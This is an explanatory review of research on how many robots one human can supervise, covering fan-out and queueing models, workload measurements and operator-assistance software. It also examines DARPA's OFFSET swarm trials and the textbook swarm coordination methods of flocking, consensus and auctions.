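Using the same controls throughout, Olsen and Wood measured a sixfold spread between a simple robot in a cluttered maze and a cleverer one in a more open maze. They drew a plateau to explain the idea that extra robots eventually bring little benefit, but decided that locating one would take too many trials. Later accounts, including *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014), wrongly credit the study with finding a plateau at about 8 robots.

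Fan-out also rose, from 0.89 to 2.54, when Olsen and Wood cut the speed of the simplest robots by two-thirds, because a slower robot takes longer to hit something. An army could raise its fan-out the same way and get less done, so fan-out should be reported with a measure of performance.

The range of 8 to 12 robots has better support. In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. In the full task, each person set the robots' paths and operated their cameras to look for victims. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots and declined from 8 to 12, as it had in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008). Workload rose with each increase in team size, and each robot accomplished less.

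One reason is that interaction time varies, although the fan-out formula treats it as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to see which needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. The first two probably take longer with every robot added. Even perfect controls would shorten only the last part, which Olsen and Wood found to be minor when a person has many robots.

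These studies describe 8 to 12 robots as a limit on "direct human control", and their participants were routing robots one at a time. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) found that navigation was what limited people, and concluded that it was the best task to automate, leaving the person to look for victims. The limit therefore applies to routing robots individually, which a swarm commander would mostly avoid.

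Becker and colleagues tested group control on a public website, where players pushed an object through a maze using 1 to 500 simulated robots that all responded to the same arrow keys. Players were fastest with around 130 robots. In a separate test, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread did better than players who saw every robot. These robots had no autonomy and no separate jobs, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a person could manage a battle. But it does make a ceiling of 12 on group control implausible, and it suggests that a commander's screen should probably not show each of a hundred robots individually.

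### Effort that grows with robots or with groups

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify tasks by command complexity, which is how the operator's effort grows as robots are added, much as computer scientists classify algorithms. Outlining an area to search on a map takes the same effort for ten robots as for a thousand. Checking whether each robot has found a victim takes effort proportional to the number of robots.

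The hardest tasks are those in which the person has to coordinate the robots by hand. If two robots push a box from two corners, correcting one knocks the other off course, so the operator has to go back and forth between them. Sycara and Lewis expect operators to fail at such tasks even with a few robots.

Real missions mix these kinds of work. If a commander directs *g* groups containing *n* robots in all, the share of the commander's time that the work takes is roughly

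*g* × *A* + *n* × *B*

where *A* is the share taken by orders to one group and *B* is the share taken by problems with one robot. Five groups that each need a 30-second order every ten minutes use 25% of a person's time, whatever their size. An order may call up a play, a prepared group behaviour that the person selects and adjusts, and better plays will shrink *A*. They do nothing for *B*, which covers stuck wheels, failed cameras and, for armed robots, the time needed to judge each attack. At a high enough ratio the second term always dominates.

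Group control also reduces flexibility, since designers have to decide most of a swarm's behaviour in advance. Sycara and Lewis report an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm gather information by switching its robots between a few preset behaviours. A program written specifically for the task did better than the people on open ground, but people who could select and redirect some of the robots did better than the program in cluttered surroundings. If this holds more widely, human direction is most useful in cluttered terrain, where robots also get stuck most often.

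### Waiting for help

Suppose that each robot needs 20 seconds of help every 30 minutes. That is 1.1% of one person's time, so 72 robots take up 80% of it and 100 robots take up 111%, which is more than anyone has. Even 72 robots will often have to wait, because their requests come at irregular intervals. In a simple model where requests arrive at random and some problems take much longer than others, the average wait before help begins is

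interaction time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of time that the person is busy.

| Robots | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 63 | 70% | 47 seconds |
| 72 | 80% | 80 seconds |
| 81 | 90% | 180 seconds |
| 100 | 111% | no stable value |

Going from 72 robots to 81 adds an eighth to the fleet and more than doubles the wait. If every problem took exactly 20 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would climb just as steeply. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies which found that operators' performance drops significantly once they are busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, an operator reaches 70% with 63 robots.

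The model slightly overestimates waiting times because it lets a robot that is already stuck ask for help again. Correcting this cuts the average wait with 72 robots to about 55 seconds. With this correction, the queue for 100 robots levels off instead of growing indefinitely, but about a dozen robots are out of action at any moment, each for roughly four minutes. Whether that matters depends on the job. A survey drone that hovers for four minutes only loses some battery, but a drone hovering in view of the enemy may be destroyed in that time.

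In the simple model, two operators do better by sharing one queue, since neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Pooling 144 of these robots would cut the average wait from 80 seconds to about 36. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) found no such gain when pairs of people ran 24 simulated rescue robots, either as a shared pool or with 12 each. Pairs who split the robots searched slightly more ground, and both groups found about the same number of victims. Sharing may have meant that each person had to keep track of all 24 robots, which is work that a queueing model leaves out.

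All these averages assume that robots fail independently of each other, and in war they often won't. A jammer affects every receiver in range, and robots running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Suppose 30 robots lose their way in one valley at once. Even if the operator is free when it happens, the last robot waits 580 seconds, nearly ten minutes, and the average wait is almost five minutes. If this happens once every five hours and nothing else goes wrong, the operator is busy only 3% of the time. A planner who looked only at average workload would conclude that this person could take on many more robots.

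### Problems that nobody notices

The operator can only work through a queue of robots if they know which robots are in it. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness, and it has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. When the operator has lost it, a robot can wait for minutes before the operator notices that it needs attention and adds it to the queue.

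Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 90 seconds of neglect and 10 of interaction, fan-out is 10, and adding 20 seconds of waiting reduces it to 4. In a simulation used to measure waiting in practice, one person supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the person changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, armed and fired the weapons.

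Counting the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused more of the delay than queues did. The prediction fell by 36% even in a highly automated version where people stepped in only for exceptions. These results come from only four drones, so they are evidence of how people lose track but a weak basis for predicting what happens with a hundred. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots that work together, similarly describes how workload rises, awareness falls and interventions get missed as one operator takes on more machines.

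Operators who trust a robot too little step in early, which measurably lowers the fan-out. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone until they stopped. The results were consistently too high, because real users redirected robots that looked likely to get into trouble and gave them short, safe goals.

Too much trust is harder to detect. An operator with automation bias, a tendency to accept what the software proposes without checking it properly, can appear to handle a very large number of robots because they spend no time on the mistakes they don't examine. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the risk grows as the software takes over more decisions. In an unfamiliar situation, the operator may no longer understand enough to tell whether the automation is working.

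Too little work also causes problems. Ten robots that each need ten seconds of help every 1,000 seconds leave their operator idle 90% of the time. Lecture slides from AFIT, the US Air Force Institute of Technology, list boredom, lost situation awareness and reduced alertness among the effects of low workload. Adding robots would fill the idle time, but a sudden cluster of failures could then affect more robots.

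In *Attune*, Zhou and Hong (2026) recorded operators' eye movements as they supervised several robots, then asked them what had caught their attention. Gaze patterns varied from person to person, so a display or a limit on the number of robots that suits the average operator may work poorly for some people.

### Software that decides which robot gets help

One remedy is to have software point out the robot that needs help. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, compared several ways of doing this in simulated rescue missions with six or eight robots. Alarms helped people notice faults sooner. But when the software showed one alarm at a time, in order of arrival, people did worse on several measures than when they could see every alarm and choose which to handle. In the first experiment, every fault took the same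 effort to fix, so the order should have made no difference.

Putting the quickest repairs first worked better. People fixed about as many robots as those who chose for themselves and overlooked fewer victims, but they were slower to mark the victims they saw. None of the arrangements changed how much ground people covered or how many victims they found. *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots*, a study of 48 people in pairs, likewise found no gain from software that suggested or forced a switch to another robot when someone had spent too long on one.

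The alarms in these experiments worked only because each robot could report that it was stuck or had lost its camera. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for such reports. Its software observed a person managing four robots and learned which situations made that person take over. It then gave the person twelve robots, switching control every few moments to the one they would most likely have picked.

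Twelve participants did significantly better with this help than without it. In a pilot version, the software only highlighted its suggestion, which confused people, and they preferred to be switched automatically. That seems to contradict what Lewis and colleagues found. The reason may be that Swamy's participants only had to steer, while the rescue operators were also searching for victims and lost their place whenever the software switched them.

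Swamy and colleagues still assume that each robot's data will show when it is in trouble. In their video-game task the data were position, direction and health, so a robot that had mistaken a barn for a command post would look normal. The method also copies the person's judgement, so if someone makes a bad choice when managing four robots, the software will repeat the error with twelve.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied a larger group of 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors. After a start-up period, its best method sends help first to robots that have failed outright, then to those most uncertain about what to do, then to those at most risk of failing. Robots learn from each correction, so they should need less help over time. The method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision as the alternatives.

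The ratio was still 10 to 1, and the supervisors in the simulation were programs. Hoque and colleagues assumed that supervisors always know what is going on and switch between robots instantly. They also assumed that robots work independently, which rules out a swarm in the usual sense. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small, partly because people chose freely among several equally good moves, so a robot trained on their choices could be uncertain even when it needed no help.

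Recognising failure is easy in this set-up because the software has a ready-made test for it, such as whether a walking robot has fallen over. The software estimates uncertainty and risk from earlier examples. A robot that makes a mistake when its estimated uncertainty is low gets a low priority for human attention. For a military force this is the most worrying gap, because enemy decoys are meant to cause such mistakes.

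In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot used its own progress and the results of earlier interventions to learn when to alert its operator. It explored better with fewer alerts, both in simulation and with real users, and its operators had less to do. The method assumes that trouble shows up as a lack of progress, and the researchers left to future work the case where several robots compete for one operator.

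*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes other methods that schedule the person as a scarce resource or have robots bid for help. Its own model lets an agent keep looking for an answer after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds one. This could shorten the queue considerably, but the agent must be able to identify what information it lacks.

Some teams assign a person to notice when a robot needs help. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training robots at scale, two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor, watches for failures and presses a key to call for a takeover, and the other steers the robot remotely. The robots don't have to monitor their own state, but watching them takes up half of the staff, and the method works only where somebody can safely stand next to the robots.

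One person can assist dozens of robotaxis when the cars usually correctly detect that they need help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice.

The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant is not a measure of fan-out, because nobody outside the company knows how busy the assistants are. Senator Ed Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car needed 20 seconds of help an hour, an assistant with 43 cars would be busy 24% of the time. If each needed two minutes, the assistant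 would have 86 minutes of work every hour.

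## What trials with large swarms found

Most laboratory studies of fan-out gave each person a dozen simulated robots or fewer. The figure of a hundred robots per person comes from trials that DARPA funded between 2017 and 2021, which used far larger groups of real robots on military training grounds. These trials show that a trained person can launch a hundred cheap robots and direct them with group orders, but they give much weaker evidence on how well the person does it or how hard the work is.

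### DARPA's OFFSET programme

DARPA called the programme OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, or OFFSET. Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, says it aimed to let infantry units use swarms of more than 250 drones in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) specifies small units and swarms of both ground and aerial robots. The programme's manager, Timothy Chung, had earlier worked on a project in which two people controlled 50 drones.

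Two teams, called "integrators", each built a complete swarm. Raytheon BBN led one, with Oregon State University and the research company SIFT, and Northrop Grumman led the other. Smaller teams, called "sprinters", contributed individual parts, such as a new tactic or sensor. Cornell University and the Michigan Tech Research Institute were among the sprinters that joined the integrators at Fort Benning, Georgia, in June 2019 (DARPA, 2019).

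After an indoor rehearsal in New York in 2018, the trials took place in California, Georgia, Mississippi and Washington state, in mock towns that the military uses to practise urban combat. DARPA cancelled one exercise because of the pandemic and held the last in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. The mock town there has 43 buildings of one to five storeys on about ten hectares.

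The enemy at Fort Campbell consisted mostly of printed markers. According to Taranta and colleagues, who built Northrop Grumman's system, the organisers put up 1,901 of them, each a square code that a cheap camera can read. They stood for doors, civilians, fighters, bombs and pieces of intelligence. Some had a Bluetooth beacon that could disable a robot that came too close. A disabled robot had to stop its task until a "medic", also a marker or a beacon, revived it. In the exercise's scenario, the swarm had to find and secure a weaponised contagion in the town.

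### One commander in a headset

The Raytheon BBN team's swarm commander worked in a cinder-block room with no view of the robots. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model on a table, and used hand controllers to turn, enlarge and point at the model.

Most orders were plays, which the team called tactics. When the commander pointed at a building and asked for surveillance, software chose the nearest suitable drones, four to photograph the walls and one for the roof. Each drone then planned its own route. Before a mission, the team combined plays into a plan with several phases, and the commander could start each phase with one signal.

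The robots also limited how much data they sent back. They read the markers using their onboard computers and sent only a short notice of what they had found, without a picture. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* suggested that managing swarms in war "could be as easy as point and click" if the results held up outside a test range.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) also answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, but their measurements show that the job was harder than that suggests. They studied the two people who took turns as commander. Both had been developing the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The team worked 20 shifts at Fort Campbell, 12 of which produced usable data. Four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated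 robots because of rain.

During each shift the commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Software combined these readings with the room's noise level to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes an experimenter asked the commander to rate stress, fatigue and several kinds of workload from 1 to 7.

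Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (The paper's figure is 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

According to the paper's abstract, workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says it stayed there for only a few minutes at a time. The data fit both descriptions but not "point and click", especially for 16 November, when the team launched as many robots as it could in front of visitors. In the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range. After the visitors left, the share fell to 5%.

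### What overloaded the commanders

The longest period of overload came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to restart the system with 30 simulated robots. The longest period on 16 November came while the same commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many the enemy markers had disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. In earlier simulations with four drones, losing track of the robots likewise caused more delay than queues did.

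The other commander recalled feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick each one by hand. In one shift, the commander had to select only simulated drones from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. In another, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, which the commander described as "flying blind."

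Overload depended surprisingly little on the number of robots. On 11 November one commander ran 80 simulated robots in an early shift and 26 in the next. Overload made up 0.9% of the estimates with 80 robots and 9.5% with 26. The 9.5% was the highest for any shift and exceeded the 7.7% for the whole of the visitors' day, when the team had 91 real robots ready to launch.

Plays may have made the commander's effort almost independent of swarm size, as the designers intended, or the measure may have been too rough to detect the effect of size. The study can't separate these explanations because the missions and the state of the software also changed from shift to shift.

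This measure of workload is open to doubt. The team could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so instead of measuring visual workload it used a constant from a model of a person supervising one large drone. Visual workload is probably the kind most likely to rise with the number of robots. The noise meter also failed at some point in every shift, and the team replaced the bad readings with random values from a plausible range.

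Errors of this kind matter because the threshold of 60 is near the top of the range of scores, where a small shift can greatly change the share above it. If the scores follow a bell curve with the study's average of 46.6 and standard deviation of 6.4, about 2% of them lie above 60. If the true scores were all five points higher, about 9% would. The true scores could also be lower than the recorded ones, since stress raises the heart rate and the software appears to have mistaken some of that stress for physical work.

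The commanders' own ratings of their workload averaged 33 after conversion to a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 47 for the sensors. But the commanders were asked only every ten minutes, so their ratings will miss most spells of overload that last two or three minutes. On 17 November, one set of questions was due while the sensors showed high workload, but a distraction kept anyone from recording the answers.

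### How many of the robots were real

The Raytheon BBN team brought 183 robots to Fort Campbell, 139 aerial and 44 ground, though it had hoped to bring at least 250. All were commercial models that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The team never launched all of them together, and in several shifts it added simulated robots that looked almost the same as the real ones on the commander's display.

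| Shift in November 2021 | Commanders | Real robots ready to launch | Simulated robots | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | 1 | 91 | 30, added after 35 minutes | 74 real robots deployed in the first 35 minutes |
| 17th, start | 1 | 118 | None | Network failures; two drones sent on a test flight |
| 17th, middle | 1 | None in use | 30, then 125 | Plan run in simulation |
| 17th, last half hour | 1 | 81 | 30 | Drones of one model fell in strong wind |
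| 18th, afternoon | 2 | 140 | 50 | 110 robots deployed, counting both kinds |

Popular Science reported that one person directed 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones. Adams and colleagues list the robots available in 14 shifts, and no shift matches that description. The only shift with more than 118 real robots had two commanders, who divided the town between them. Oregon State University says the researchers deployed up to 250 vehicles at once, but the team owned fewer than 250 real robots.

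In the listed shifts, a lone commander never had a hundred real robots in action, and the total passes a hundred only when simulated ones are included. Simulated robots are easier to command because they don't block one another or fall while flying. On 17 November the wind reached 28 miles per hour, and drones of an older model began to fall almost as soon as the mission started. For several minutes the commander could not call the others back because the interface was not receiving their positions.

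Even on the 16th, when the network held, 17 of the 91 robots did not deploy in the first 35 minutes. Most of the drones that took off were back within 15 minutes, because they had finished their task, run low on battery or met a hostile marker. A team member then walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive the disabled drones, others changed the batteries, and the commander sent the drones out again. The commander therefore handled large numbers of robots in bursts, with disabled drones rejoining the swarm. The study gives no overall count of robots that broke down or failed to launch.

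The commander also had help. Safety spotters stood around the range with phones that vibrated if a robot came too close, and another person ran the software that passed orders to the robots. The commander, the "single human" in the paper's title, entered all the orders, but a colleague often told the commander which buildings to search. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

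### Northrop Grumman's 174 robots

The better evidence on one person commanding more than a hundred real robots comes from the other integrator, Northrop Grumman. It brought 274 robots to Fort Campbell: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground vehicles and 19 small aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. The team used more robots in each run, until one operator was directing 174 at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

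The operator drew on a map with a mouse, marking areas to search, routes to follow and places to avoid. One opening plan used only nine group orders, called plays, and 14 sketched shapes or settings to send out every available robot in three stages, a minute apart.

Taranta and colleagues reported a ratio of more than 150 robots to one person, but they counted only the operator. A separate commander set the objectives, followed the mission and told the operator what to do next. A "health engineer" watched the network and dealt with faulty robots. A field operations officer organised the launch area with eight or nine support staff, and an engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network.

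The ratio falls to 58 robots per person when the commander and the health engineer are included, and to about 13 when everyone is counted. The team says it divided the roles partly by how much work one person could handle. In effect, the health engineer took over much of the work that grows with every added robot, so the operator could concentrate on giving orders to groups.

The figure of 174 also does not measure fan-out, because robots sat idle when hardware faults and limited autonomy left the operator with no useful order to give. Taranta and colleagues do not say how many robots sat idle or for how long. The ground robots could not reliably enter buildings because of errors in their sensors and position estimates, so the team spent most of its time on reconnaissance, the first of the mission's four phases.

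The swarm searched reasonably well, finding about 600 markers in the first 20 minutes of a run with 100 robots. There were no similar runs with 50 or 150 robots, so it is unclear how much the last 50 contributed. The team did not measure the operator's workload and left a proper user study for later.

The two teams' results are therefore hard to combine. The team that exceeded a hundred robots did not measure workload. The other team did, but none of its listed shifts had a hundred real robots in action under one commander.

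On 18 November both fleets used the town together, because DARPA wanted to field the largest swarm ever. The Raytheon BBN team had 140 real robots in its launch area and Northrop Grumman had 181, for a total of 321. But the teams kept to separate halves of the town, and their only direct contact was sharing their robots' positions. They therefore operated as two swarms, each with fewer than 250 real robots.

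### What a demonstration can establish

The Fort Campbell runs were demonstrations, which can prove that something is possible by doing it once. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the number of robots, keep the rest as constant as possible, and repeat the comparison often enough to rule out luck. This is very hard to do with large swarms of real robots. Becker and colleagues, who had worked with more than a hundred real robots, turned to online simulation because repeating such tests was too much of a logistical burden.

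Northrop Grumman's demonstration shows that one person can direct far more than a dozen real robots through group orders. The operators in both teams were experts in their own systems, and most had taken part in earlier exercises, so the result may not extend to an infantry sergeant with a few weeks of training.

The printed markers made the job easier because a correctly read code identifies exactly what the robot has found. Without them, software would have to classify a person in a window as a fighter or not from camera images, and it would sometimes be wrong. Adams and colleagues expect such errors to add to the commander's workload. They also note that video from the robots was of little use outdoors in earlier exercises, because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable. A commander who had to confirm each target by eye would therefore have needed a different system.

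The enemy adapted little and never attacked the commander. The Raytheon BBN team designed its interface for someone with fast, reliable links to the robots. The longest overload in the study coincided with network failures at Fort Campbell, which were accidents rather than jamming. A capable enemy would try to cause such failures at the worst moment, so the workload figures are probably a better guide to disaster relief, which the researchers also have in mind, than to war.

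### Traffic jams at the launch site

Some questions about large swarms are easier to study in simulation. In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) simulated many drones leaving a small area at once. CCAST is the Raytheon BBN team's system. DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small.

The team planned for 240 robots. Satellite navigation could get each robot's position wrong by up to five metres, so the robots needed space between them to avoid collisions. The area the team expected to have at Fort Campbell would hold only 206 robots at what the team considered the minimum safe spacing. Earlier exercises had suggested that twice that spacing was often necessary to prevent jams.

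Brown and Adams then ran 800 simulated missions for each of two training sites. In each mission, 60 drones took off to inspect 12 buildings. The researchers varied the distance between drones on the ground from two to five metres and sent them off together or in up to six waves, 90 seconds apart. They recorded a drone as blocked whenever it could not find a clear path.

- Wider spacing reduced the total time that drones spent blocked, with little further gain beyond four metres in most cases.
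- Two or three waves generally worked better than one. In some plans, adding more waves made the jams longer again.
- Staggering the rows like a honeycomb saved space but caused more congestion than a square grid.

The number of blockages was a misleading measure. It was often lowest when the jam was worst, because drones stuck above the launch area never got far enough to meet new obstacles. A commander's display that counted only new blockages could look reassuring as the swarm stopped moving.

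Brown and Adams checked the simulator by comparing 20 simulated runs with the first hour of the real shift on 16 November. The timing of blockages was similar, with a correlation of 0.82, even though the simulation had no enemy and no commander stepping in. The real drones had 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less, 195 of which cleared within 30 seconds, and very few that lasted longer than a minute.

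The drones mostly had to clear these blockages themselves. At 20 seconds each, the 241 blockages would have given the commander 80 minutes of work in a single hour. The commander sometimes stepped in by moving a drone to a different height or cancelling its task. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in sooner than usual, which contributed to the overload in the first five minutes.

In a crowded launch area, each new robot can get in the way of the others, so doubling the swarm may more than double the calls for help. Simple estimates of how many robots one person can handle usually leave this out, because they assume that each robot needs the same amount of help whatever the size of the swarm. A larger launch area or several separate ones would reduce the congestion, but would also spread out the people who change the batteries.

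### When the swarm changes size

The number of active robots at Fort Campbell rose and fell sharply as drones launched, ran into hostile markers and came back. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether such changes affect operators separately from swarm size, in a controlled experiment but with a much simpler task.

Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a screen. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw between 4 and 20 drones per clip, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

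After a small increase in the number of drones, people generally rated the workload the same as or lower than when the previous clip had shown that same number. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. Twelve drones could therefore feel slightly harder to someone who had just watched 14 than to someone who had just watched ten. These small changes had no clear effect on accuracy.

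With changes of eight or more drones, the lingering effect on workload disappeared, and accuracy now fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh. They advise designers to add robots gradually where possible, and to consider using large changes to remove the lingering effect. Adding robots gradually is sensible, but using a large increase this way is risky because people made more mistakes after one.

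The effects were modest, and the paper reports averages and standard errors without significance tests. Participants only watched the drones and gave no orders, and the researchers point out that software could do most of this monitoring. No one saw more than 24 drones, so the results are weak evidence about a swarm of a hundred.

Losing robots also affects workload differently in the field. Several participants felt relieved when the number of drones dropped, because there was less to watch. But at Fort Campbell on 16 November, a sharp drop gave the commander more to do, since somebody had to find out which robots were gone, whether they had finished their tasks and what was left to send. A display that showed this information automatically might reduce workload more than carefully controlling the swarm's size.

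## How the robots coordinate among themselves

Robots that receive a group order have to divide up the work among themselves, avoid colliding and cover for lost robots. Engineers have had methods for each of these tasks for decades, but predicting what a large group will do when it uses several methods at once is much harder.

### Four ways to organise a swarm

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes four arrangements, from the most centralised to the least:

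- Under central control, every robot reports to one planner, which gives each robot its task.
- In a hierarchy, leaders direct squads of robots and take their own orders from the level above.
- Under consensus, the robots exchange messages and settle on a plan by voting or by auction.
- Under emergent coordination, nothing plans for the group. Each robot reacts to what it senses nearby, as birds do in a flock, and a group pattern results.

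In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) rate a slightly different set of arrangements on resilience, speed and predictability. The table combines their judgements with Scharre's for a swarm of 100 robots.

| Arrangement | Messages | Speed | If one robot fails | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | About 200 per update, all through one planner | Finds a good plan quickly, reacts slowly to surprises | Losing the planner can stop the whole swarm | High |
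| Hierarchy | A similar total, spread over several leaders | Reacts quickly within a squad, but orders take longer to pass down | Losing a leader can strand its squad | Fairly high |
| Consensus | Short messages between neighbours, over several rounds | Depends on how well the network connects the robots | No single point of failure, but a faulty robot can mislead others | Medium |
| Emergent | None needed | Reacts at once, but may take long to reach a good overall result | Little effect | Low |

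These are expert opinions, and neither source tested the arrangements against each other. Whether they hold also depends on the design. A central planner aboard one robot need not be a fatal weakness if another robot can take over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention simple rules for choosing the successor, such as picking the robot with the lowest tail number or the highest altitude. But every robot that might take over needs the computing power to lead, which makes more of the robots expensive.

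Real systems mix the arrangements. At Fort Campbell, the Raytheon BBN team's software picked drones for a task, and each drone then planned its own route. Scharre suggests a swarm could also switch between them during a mission, planning centrally while it has good links and falling back on local decisions when jamming cuts those links.

### Moving by reacting to neighbours

The best-known rules for moving as a group come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without drawing a path for each one. His simulated birds, which he called "boids", repeat a short routine for every frame of the film:

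1. Find the position, speed and heading of nearby birds.
2. Steer away from any that are too close.
3. Match the speed and heading of the others.
4. Steer towards the middle of the nearby group.
5. If these aims conflict, put avoiding collisions first, then matching speed and heading, then staying close.

A drone could follow the same routine using a camera or a short-range radio. Changing the preferred distance changes what the group does. In the interview *How to Manage a Swarm* (Roght, 2017), Scharre explains that a rule to stay neither too close to other robots nor too far from them can spread a swarm over an area, for reconnaissance or to build a communications network.

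Air University's *Designing for Doctrine Decentralized Execution in Unmanned Swarms* recommends rules like these for military drones, and argues that controlling each drone's behaviour controls the flock. But Reynolds spent a good deal of effort on flocks that did not move as he intended.

The three rules don't give the flock a destination. Designers have to add a goal, such as a pull towards the search area, and each addition can interfere with the other rules. If a strong pull draws fifty drones towards a narrow street, they may crowd together until collision avoidance brings them all to a halt.

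### Agreeing on a shared value

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as a heading or the distance to a target. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a rule that achieves this without a leader. In each round, every robot compares its value with those of its neighbours and moves part of the way towards them:

new value = own value + *e* × (sum of each neighbour's value minus own value)

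Here *e* is a small fraction that sets the size of the step. Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, so that A and C can each exchange messages only with B. A estimates that a target is 100 metres from a landmark, B estimates 130 metres and C estimates 190 metres, and *e* is one-third.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 130 | 190 |
| 1 | 110 | 140 | 170 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
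| 3 | 127 | 140 | 153 |

After ten rounds all three estimates are within a metre of 140, the average of the original estimates, although A and C never exchanged a message. Any number of robots will converge on the average of their estimates in this way if the links work in both directions, the steps are small enough and a chain of links connects every robot to every other.

The time needed to reach agreement depends on the shape of the network. In a line of 100 robots with the same step size, the most persistent disagreements take about 2,100 rounds to halve, or three and a half minutes at ten rounds a second. If every robot could receive every other robot's value, they would agree in one round with *e* at one-hundredth, but the network would need thousands of links. A compromise is to redirect some links at random so that they join distant robots. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that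 this can improve the measure that governs speed by several orders of magnitude.

One faulty robot can spoil the result. If C's sensor sticks at 190 and C never updates its value, A and B will both drift to 190. If two robots stick at different values, the group never agrees.

Averaging also doesn't work for many decisions. If half the swarm saw a vehicle to the east and the other half saw one to the west, the average position is in an empty field between them. Robots need a vote to choose between separate options, and an auction to share out tasks.

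### Dividing up tasks by auction

In an auction, each robot works out what a task would cost it, in time or battery charge, and broadcasts that figure as a bid. Suppose three drones have to photograph a bridge, a crossroads and a farm, one each. Their flight times in minutes are:

| | Bridge | Crossroads | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Robot 2 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Robot 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

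A greedy auction accepts the lowest bid available, removes that robot and that task, and repeats. Robot 1 wins the bridge with a bid of 2 minutes, and Robot 3 then wins the farm with a bid of 5. Robot 2 has to take the crossroads, 10 minutes away. The total flying time is 17 minutes.

The best plan sends Robot 1 to the crossroads, Robot 2 to the bridge and Robot 3 to the farm, and their times add up to 12 minutes. The last photograph arrives after five minutes, compared with ten under the greedy auction. The auction saved one minute at the bridge by sending Robot 1 there, but no other robot could reach the crossroads quickly.

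In a better auction, each robot bids the extra time its second choice would take. Robot 1 offers 2 for the bridge, because the crossroads would take it only two minutes longer. Robot 2 offers 6. Robot 2 therefore gets the bridge, Robot 3 gets the farm with an offer of 2, and Robot 1 takes the crossroads. In the full version, prices rise as robots outbid each other, and the total time is within a small, known margin of the best possible.

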